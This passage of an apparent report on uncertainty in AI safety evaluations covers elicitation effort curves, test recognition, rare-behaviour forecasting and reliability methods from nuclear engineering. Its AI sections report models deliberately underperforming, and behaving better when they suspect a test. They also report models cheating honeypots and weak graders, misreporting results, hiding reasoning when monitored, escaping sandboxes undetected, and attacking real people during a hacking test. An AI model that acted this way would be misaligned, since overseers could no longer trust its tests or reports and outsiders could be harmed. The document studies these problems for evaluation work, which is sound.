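If $q_0$ is zero, the factor is 20 when $q_1$ is 95% and 2 when $q_1$ is 50%. The value of $q_1$ comes from the control model, so it is too high if the model under test resists elicitation better than the control, for example because it recognises that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform without being trained to. However, a model that has to reason in writing about whether to hold back may be easier to catch.

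### Estimating the gap for a new model

An effort curve plots the score against the effort that went into elicitation. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau in the range tested. For a budget of $B$ tokens, such a curve has the form

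$$s(B) = a + b\log_{10} B$$

so each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same number of points, $b$.

Suppose the model in the 100-task test scored 20% with 1 million tokens per task and 26% with 10 million. If each tenfold increase in tokens kept adding 6 percentage points, the model would cross the developer's 30% threshold at about 46 million tokens and reach 32% at 100 million. The developer could check this by running the test with the larger budget, or at least report that a tenfold increase would probably put the model above the threshold. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the test stopped too early to find the model's limit.

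A flat curve shows only that more of one kind of effort has stopped helping. The same model might improve again with a harness that kept better notes. An evaluator can plot similar curves against hours of work on the harness or the number of fine-tuning examples, although hours of skilled work are harder to standardise than tokens.

Evaluators can also have several teams elicit the same model separately. If three teams reach 20%, 24% and 35%, the first team's score understates the model's capability by about 15 points or more, allowing for sampling error. Close agreement is less informative, since teams that read the same papers tend to try the same things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, recommends separating the people who attack a model's safeguards from those who build them, to reduce shared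 blind spots.

Another method is to retest an old model with newer techniques and compare the result with its score at release. This directly estimates how much the original evaluators missed, if the model's weights are unchanged and nobody has tuned the new harness on the test's tasks. But past gaps may not predict future ones. Models from before November 2025 gained little from larger token budgets, so a gap measured on them would have been too small for the models that followed.

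### What published studies disclose

Readers can judge the gap only if a study describes its elicitation, and most academic studies describe very little of it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract the details and could get the full text of 4,766 of the papers.

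| Detail | Share of relevant full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model could use tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The last figure improved from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from the first months of 2026. A reader who doesn't know whether a model had tools or a reasoning mode can't place its score on an effort curve. But a missing detail doesn't prove that elicitation was weak, and most of these are not safety evaluations.

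Many papers also tested models that were already out of date. On an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI, the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test. That lag is roughly 30% larger than the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The size of this lag is uncertain because most papers gave no test date, and Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that did give a date, the median lag was 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts nevertheless included conclusions about AI in general.

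Modest losses from several settings can add up. If nine settings each cut a model's performance by 10%, independently of one another, the model would keep only 39% of its performance. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a chain of nine downgrades that lowers a software benchmark score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the downgrades are based on direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model, so the example probably overstates the effect of the settings alone.

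### How far to elicit

Evaluators disagree about how much effort to put into eliciting a model's capabilities in a safety test. Some think they should match the effort of a realistic attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that ties elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models and lists fine-tuning, better prompts and multi-agent set-ups among the methods. The review gives the framework 75% on this criterion and calls for more detail about the resources it assumes attackers have.

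The other view is that evaluators should get as much out of the model as they can. Bowen and colleagues say that a test without safeguards should ideally reflect the model's full capabilities. Le and colleagues favour editing a model's weights or internal activity because this gives a more conservative estimate than prompting. Attackers may also be better resourced than expected. Shah and colleagues take a middle course. They give their red team advantages that an attacker wouldn't have, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because an attacker may work much harder than the testers.

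Evaluators who try to elicit as much capability as possible have no obvious place to stop. If performance keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, a larger budget would always elicit more. Heavy fine-tuning also starts to teach the model new skills instead of eliciting those it already has. Maximum effort can also make results harder to compare. AISI caps some of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple harness, knowing that this understates what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate the length of task they can handle.

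For a decision about a particular release, it seems better to estimate what a specified attacker could elicit, as long as the specification includes money, skill, time and access. Access matters most because users of a hosted model usually can't edit its weights, but anybody can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A test without fine-tuning would therefore be far too weak for an open release. Publishing the whole effort curve would let readers who expect a better-funded attacker look up the corresponding point.

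### What an upper bound needs

A test score alone can't establish an upper bound on how dangerous a model is. A developer who claims such a bound must also make assumptions, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* divides into those about the people who will use the model and those about the model itself.

The testers must be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber and are more capable than the lone terrorists who might misuse a hosted model. Testers can't meet this standard once the weights are public, because no red team can match the whole research community, which will keep improving its methods for years. If the weights stay secure, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if the score rises.

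An evaluation also measures a model's full capability only if the model isn't deliberately underperforming. A developer could argue that the model isn't capable of strategic underperformance, as Redwood Research believed of the models it discussed, but this argument weakens as models improve. Otherwise, the developer has to train the underperformance away, which works only if a model that underperforms on the test tasks would also underperform on the training tasks, and if the training penalises it for doing so.

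Either condition can fail. The second hiding model in Taylor and colleagues' contest underperformed on only one set of tasks, so training on other tasks had no underperformance to correct. Training also can't penalise poor work that nobody recognises as poor, and such work is more likely to go unnoticed as models become more capable than the people who write the demonstrations and grade the answers. Even good human demonstrations may lead a model away from its own best methods. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did.

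The developer would therefore have to attach conditions to any upper bound for the 100-task test. It might say that a small team with public harnesses, at most 10 million tokens per task and no access to the weights would score below 30%, provided that the model has no hidden ability that fine-tuning on these tasks does not bring out.

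## Uncertainty about untested capabilities and behaviour outside the test

A developer who met all of those conditions would have an upper bound on how often one kind of attacker succeeds at tasks like these 100. Success at separate steps of a cyberattack may still be a poor measure of the ability to carry out a whole attack. The model may also behave differently in real use, or be able to do something dangerous that none of the tasks involves. More runs of the same test would not settle any of these doubts, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

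### Whether the tasks measure the ability

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or tendency its makers claim it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when construct validity is low.

The longer of AISI's two simulated cyberattacks has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at 90% of individual steps would finish only about 3% of such attacks if every step had to work the first time and failures were independent. If it could retry each step ten times, it would finish nearly all of them. The same score on separate steps can therefore correspond to very different levels of danger. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by running several models on both the separate steps and the full attack, then checking how well the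 step scores predict completed attacks.

This check is impossible when no test of the full ability exists. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, whose results somebody can check. METR based this mainly on one model-training task and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher. It was harder to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research, because research also involves choosing problems and judging unclear results. METR thought full automation unlikely but was uncertain.

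Tests of propensity have the same problem. The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark of "honeypots", environments that tempt a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, and the next lowest rate was about 30%, for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable grader. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, the benchmark measured willingness to take recognisable bait rather than honesty.

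Reading individual transcripts can expose errors of this kind in either direction. At first, peralice thought the graders' flags on Fable 5.2 were false alarms, but then found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. An automated judge flagged a few cases, but in every one that people reviewed, the model had a reasonable justification or had apparently misunderstood the scenario.

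### Test recognition as a shared error

Even a test of the right ability can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and acts differently. Let $t$ be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and $u$ the share of real uses in which it believes so. Let $h_T$ be its rate of harmful acts when it has that belief, and $h_N$ its rate when it doesn't. If the test resembles real use in every other way, then

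$$\text{rate in the test} - \text{rate in use} = (t-u)(h_T-h_N)$$

The number of runs doesn't appear in this equation. Every run shares the error, so averaging can't remove it.

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 4% of real uses but in only 1% of runs when it believes it is in a test, and it recognises every test. One harmful act in 100 runs gives a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 5.4%, which happens to include 4%. With 100 harmful acts in 10,000 runs, the interval is 0.8% to 1.2%, which excludes 4% because the extra runs only make the estimate of the model's behaviour in tests more precise.

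Under this equation, recognising a test causes no bias if the model behaves the same way whatever it believes, or if it suspects a test equally often in real use. Souly and colleagues rely on the second possibility when they separate suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. For example, a request to help retrain an AI model might make the tested model suspicious in any setting. If it receives such requests equally often in the test and in use, $t$ and $u$ will be about equal.

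To make their environment realistic, Souly and colleagues imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They took records of AISI staff using the real agent, ran the same tasks in their imitation, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests far more easily, often pointing to the high stakes. So the imitation removed most of the suspicion caused by the environment, but not that caused by the task. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they note that a model might sabotage research only when confident it would not be caught.

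### Voiced suspicion and changed behaviour

Most published measurements count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never visibly did, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so it may have done so there. A model that mentions a test does not necessarily believe it is in one, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

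The rates for more recent models are mostly higher. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the same figure. The three studies used different scenarios and definitions, so the 29% and 96% figures do not show a clean trend. None of these figures measures how much the suspicion changed what the models did.

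Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to answering that question. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse, better or much the same without that awareness.

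An experiment can measure the effect by changing only what the model has reason to believe. In one honeypot, peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a few days on this one environment and chose the wording that had seemed most telling in earlier tests, so the size of the effect may not generalise. The 34% may also understate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, since it could have suspected one without the added line. 凤凰网 reports a related effect in OpenAI's tests, where agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

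A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If that belief caused the attacks, a test would overstate the danger in settings that the model knew to be real. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so the belief may have been partly an excuse. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation, which seems right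 because the model may be wrong about that.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in investigations of this incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Adding a cue, as peralice did, shows how a model's behaviour changes when it becomes more suspicious that it is being tested. To learn how an already suspicious model would act if it weren't suspicious, evaluators can try to suppress the relevant internal activity. Apollo Research (2026), a safety organisation, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

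Records of real use provide more direct evidence, but only if monitors notice harmful acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December post, concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, according to 凤凰网, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning, and it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

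### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a hundred refusals in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. If the unwanted output is a specific sentence, an evaluator can compute its probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for it to appear. For behaviour that can take many forms, the evaluator has to sample many responses, which takes far more computation.

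The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which

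$$-\log\bigl(-\log Q(n)\bigr) = \frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

when $n$ is large. Plotted against $\log n$, the left-hand side is a straight line. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line.

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method then forecasts an exponent of about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.8, or a probability of about 1.7%, for one in 100,000. A test with one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have recorded no harmful output.

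Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of generated queries that they had not used for fitting. In the misuse experiment, the queries were requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another experiment used system prompts for various jobs, followed by multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, power-seeking. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

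| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a set threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts that produce one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability, the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. A safety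 decision would need uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts, which Jones and colleagues list as future work.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, but a real deployment may be a million times larger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk and uses the results to forecast the worst case among unseen queries. Its check used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst case in the remaining 70%, a set only 2.3 times as large.

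Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this assumption fails, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt their queries to a model and that users find new uses for it. The assumption also fails when a model can recognise a test, because a model with the same weights and settings can treat a test differently from real use only if the inputs differ.

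### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

Engineers who certify critical software faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show with 95% confidence that the requirement is met.

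The amount of testing depends on both the rate claimed and the confidence required:

| Failure rate below | Clean trials for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

A clean record is also a weak basis for predicting a longer one. If all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, then after a million clean trials the chance of another million without a failure is about 50%. That chance is higher if the evaluator assigns some probability to the system having no faults, as Rushby and colleagues do with *q*. But that probability would need support from evidence other than the trials, and it is hard to see what could provide it for a large language model.

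According to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Littlewood and Strigini deny having proposed a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, though readers have often credited them with one. Faster computers had already made very long simulated tests feasible. With tests that long, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test software is trustworthy and whether the procedure for checking outputs makes mistakes. An AI evaluator might likewise be able to complete three million short runs, but if the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, a clean record puts no limit on how often that harm occurs.

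The trials are evidence about real use only if they represent it. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Suppose that one real use in 1,000 involves a situation missing from the test, such as a language or tool that the evaluators left out. The model might fail in all of those uses, so no number of trials without failures can lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

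Fixing failures as they appear brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time between failures was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. This is a serious difficulty for AI developers, because retraining a model to remove one failure can change its responses to everything else.

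### Capabilities and failures that nobody tested for

AISI's July 2026 test was meant to measure hacking skill. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the test did not measure whether it would attack outsiders along the way. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 35% for this set-up. That interval can be calculated now that somebody has noticed the behaviour and counted it, but an error bar on the hacking score would not have covered it.

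Evaluators can look for such failures in transcripts collected for other purposes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and that staff found a fourth incident while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found no other cases as severe. This is good evidence about incidents that leave signs of internet access, but much weaker evidence about harms that the scan could not detect.

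An untested capability has no trials from which to calculate a rate, so any rate from 0% to 100% fits the data equally well. An evaluator could instead use the record of earlier models. If none of ten earlier models had turned out to have a serious capability that its evaluators overlooked, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such surprises would be about 26%. But that calculation assumes the new model comes from the same population as the earlier ones, and abilities can increase sharply from one model to the next. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI tested models on mathematics problems they had to solve without writing out their working, the hardest level any earlier model reached would take a strong student about six minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for the hardest level GPT-6 Astra reached.

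Developers therefore have to rely largely on judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that its tests have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It also lists as limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A developer could replace "very unlikely" with 2% to make the judgement easier to compare with others and to use in a decision. This would not add any evidence, and a reader should not give such a number the same weight as a rate based on counted trials. Nuclear regulators face the same difficulty with accidents missing from their models, and call it completeness uncertainty.

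A developer can still state which abilities and situations its tests covered, who looked for others and how, and what would limit the damage if they missed something. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and incident response plans. Releasing a system to a small group first tests it under real conditions, including ones that no test writer imagined, but someone still has to recognise the failures.

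## Nested uncertainty propagation in reliability engineering

When a failure is too rare to count, an analyst can try to calculate its probability from parts whose behaviour is better known. Engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. To combine random variation in the parts with their own uncertainty about them, they use nested propagation, a calculation with two loops. The outer loop draws values for the unknown quantities, and the inner loop simulates random outcomes given those values.

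### Probabilities of frequencies

The idea behind the method was set out for risk analysts by Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a person's degree of belief. Somebody who has to give the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin can answer with one number. Somebody who has to predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses needs a whole distribution, because the coin may be biased. If $\phi$ is that share and $p(\phi)$ is the distribution, the answer about the next toss follows from the answer about the 10,000:

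$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \phi\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

The reverse doesn't work, just as a 1% chance of harm on the next use did not distinguish the hypothetical models A and B.

Kaplan and Garrick apply this to risk, which they define by what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. An analyst who has listed the possible accidents can draw a risk curve, which plots how often the damage reaches or exceeds each level. To show how confident the analyst is in that curve, Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves, each labelled with a probability. A reader can then pick a level of damage, such as 100 deaths, and find the analyst's 90% confidence upper bound on how often the damage reaches or exceeds it.

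### The two loops

To produce such a family by computer, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Draw a value for every unknown parameter, such as a failure rate, from a distribution that represents current knowledge.
2. Hold those values fixed, simulate the chance events many times, and record the damage each time.
3. Store the resulting risk curve.
4. Go back to step 1 and repeat, perhaps 1,000 times.
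5. At each level of damage, sort the stored curves and report their median and, for example, their 5th and 95th percentiles.

Step 2 is the inner loop. Each curve describes aleatory uncertainty, and the spread between curves is epistemic.

Suppose a remote station has two pumps of the same design, a main one and a backup, and nobody can repair either for a year. Both run all the time, and the station floods if both fail. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), treat a pump's failures as random and its underlying failure rate as a fixed but unknown number. If failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that a pump fails within $t$ years is

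$$P(\text{fails by } t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

The engineer thinks the rate is 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5 per year, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. In the inner loop, a computer would draw a random lifetime for each pump at the chosen rate and count how many pumps failed before the year was over. With only three possible rates, the formula gives the results exactly:

| Failure rate per year | Probability of this rate | A given pump fails | Both pumps fail |
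|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 39% | 15% |
| Pooled | | 15% | 4.3% |

An analyst gets the last row by drawing a new rate for every simulated year and pooling the results into one distribution. The 4.3% is a correct probability of flooding, given what the engineer believes, but it isn't close to the figure for any of the three rates. An owner who sees only that number can't tell that it comes almost entirely from the 25% chance of a bad design, or that a test would be very valuable. If ten more pumps of this design ran for a year without a failure, the probability of the highest rate would drop from 25% to 0.4%, and the chance of flooding from 4.3% to 0.5%.

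Pooling too early can also produce a wrong answer. An analyst who knows only that each pump has a 15% chance of failing might multiply 15% by 15% to get the chance that both fail. The result, 2.3%, is about half the correct figure because the pumps have the same unknown failure rate, so if one is unreliable the other is too. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's name for this kind of study.) The correlation matters when analysts estimate the probabilities of two or more events from the same data. In the two-loop method, they must use the same draw of the failure rate for both pumps.

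### How the method entered nuclear regulation

The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear power plants. An official review committee criticised it in 1978, and according to Kaplan and Garrick the main complaint was about the uncertainty of its risk curves. Later studies put much more work into the outer loop. The best known, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, covered five US plants. Its analysts followed each accident from the first equipment failure through the release of radioactive material to the harm outside the plant. Expert panels supplied distributions for important physical questions that data could not settle.

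For the Surry plant in Virginia, NRC analysts repeated this chain of calculations for 200 sets of parameter values. They chose the sets by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each parameter into 200 equally likely intervals and draws one value from each. The sample therefore covers the extremes of every parameter, which 200 random draws might miss.

For much of a plant model, the inner loop needs no simulation. Siu and colleagues explain that if the events that start accidents occur randomly at a constant rate, the frequency of an accident sequence is the frequency of its starting event times the probabilities of the failures that follow. For example, if a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, and its backup generators then all fail with a probability of 0.001, this sequence has a frequency of 0.00005 per year. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies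 of all the sequences that damage the reactor core. Core damage means that the fuel is so badly damaged that the radioactive material released from it could significantly affect public health if it escaped. The analyst only has to repeat this arithmetic for each outer draw. Analysts still need an inner loop where algebra isn't enough, as in later NRC studies of accident consequences, which run it over many possible weather conditions.

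### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

NUREG-1855, the guidance by Drouin and colleagues, divides epistemic uncertainty into three types. Only parameter uncertainty routinely goes into the outer loop. It concerns the numbers in the model, such as failure rates and human error probabilities.

Model uncertainty arises when experts have several ways to represent something and don't agree on which is best. For instance, they may not know how the seals on a coolant pump behave when cooling stops, or whether an emergency needs one working pump or two. Analysts usually pick one assumption, then rerun the calculation with others to see whether the decision would change. They could instead give each alternative a probability and sample from them in the outer loop. NUREG-1150 did this, but Drouin and colleagues say it is not typical.

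Completeness uncertainty includes deliberate omissions, such as accidents during shutdown. An analyst can try to show with a pessimistic calculation that these add little to the risk. Other omissions are hard to model, including the effects of ageing and of how well an organisation runs its plant. For causes that nobody has recognised, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins.

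As a result, the published range for a plant is usually narrower than the analysts' full uncertainty. Siu and colleagues collected ranges for core damage frequency from 1980s studies. These ranges typically covered only parameter uncertainty, yet in most of them the 95th percentile was nearly ten times the 5th, or more.

### Whether to decide on the mean or a high percentile

Once the outer loop has produced a distribution of frequencies, a regulator must compare it with a limit. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5th percentile of 0.1 and a 95th percentile of 10 per 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve, the median is 1.0 and the mean is 2.7. The mean lies at the 76th percentile because the few very high values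 pull it up. If the limit were 5 in the same units, the plant would pass if the regulator used the mean but fail if it used the 95th percentile.

When NRC staff wrote their main guidance on changes to plants, they considered using two criteria, such as the mean and the 90th percentile, but settled on the mean alone. The mean is easy to compute, and it takes some account of uncertainty because a long upper tail raises it. It is also the right figure for estimating the expected number of accidents. But plants with the same mean can have very different upper percentiles, and a regulator who compares only means will treat those plants alike.

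Aircraft rules take the more cautious approach. Designers must use a "basis value" for a material's strength, which a stated share of pieces will exceed, with a stated level of confidence. The share allows for random variation between pieces, and the confidence level allows for having tested only a few of them. *Cutting the Double Loop* (del Rosario, Fenrich and Iaccarino, 2018) simulated the design of a tube under tension and found that this rule still did not control the chance of failure. Depending on the target reliability, the tubes came out stronger than necessary or too weak. The rule applies its margin to the material's strength, while the chance of failure also depends on the load.

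Choosing between the mean and a high percentile is partly a decision about how cautious to be, so it seems best to do it openly at the decision stage. In 1991, an NRC advisory committee warned against combining cautious assumptions in the analysis with a cautious decision rule. Nobody can then tell how much caution the result contains, and resources may go to the wrong problems.

### Cost and ways to avoid the full double loop

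The total number of simulations in a double loop is the number of outer draws multiplied by the number of inner simulations per draw. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes roughly a million inner simulations. With 1,000 outer draws, the total is a billion simulations, which would take about 32 years on a single processor at one second each. del Rosario and colleagues call the approach intractable for all but the simplest problems.

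The shortcut that takes the least computation is to skip the outer loop and run the inner one with the best estimate of each parameter. In the tube example, this left an unacceptable share of designs less reliable than intended. Whenever the sample of material happened to be stronger than average, the designer made the tube too thin, and the procedure did not compensate for that. Another single-loop method, used in the pooled row of the pump table, averages over the unknown parameters and gives a correct overall probability but no family of curves.

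Other methods keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart at a lower cost. One is to reuse simulations. Suppose an analyst has simulated $N$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with parameter value $\theta$ and now wants the failure probability at a different value $\theta'$. Instead of simulating again, the analyst can weight each old case by how much likelier it is under the new value:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \theta') \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} I_j\,\frac{p(x_j \mid \theta')}{p(x_j \mid \theta)}$$

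Here $I_j$ is 1 if case $j$ failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate becomes unreliable if $\theta'$ is far from $\theta$, because a few cases then carry nearly all the weight. Del Rosario and colleagues use a related technique to estimate, from one set of simulations, how fast the failure probability changes with each parameter. They then add just enough margin to reach the desired reliability at a chosen level of confidence. They name unknown unknowns as a kind of epistemic uncertainty that this method doesn't handle.

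Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, proposed replacing random sampling with arithmetic on short lists. Each list holds the possible values of an uncertain number and their probabilities, as in the pump table. Multiplying two independent numbers with three possible values each gives nine products, each with its own probability. This is quick for a few inputs, but the lists grow fast unless the analyst keeps merging nearby values. The analyst can also fit a simple formula to a modest number of runs of a slow simulator and then run both loops on the formula, but errors in the formula add another source of uncertainty.

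### Inputs with no defensible distribution

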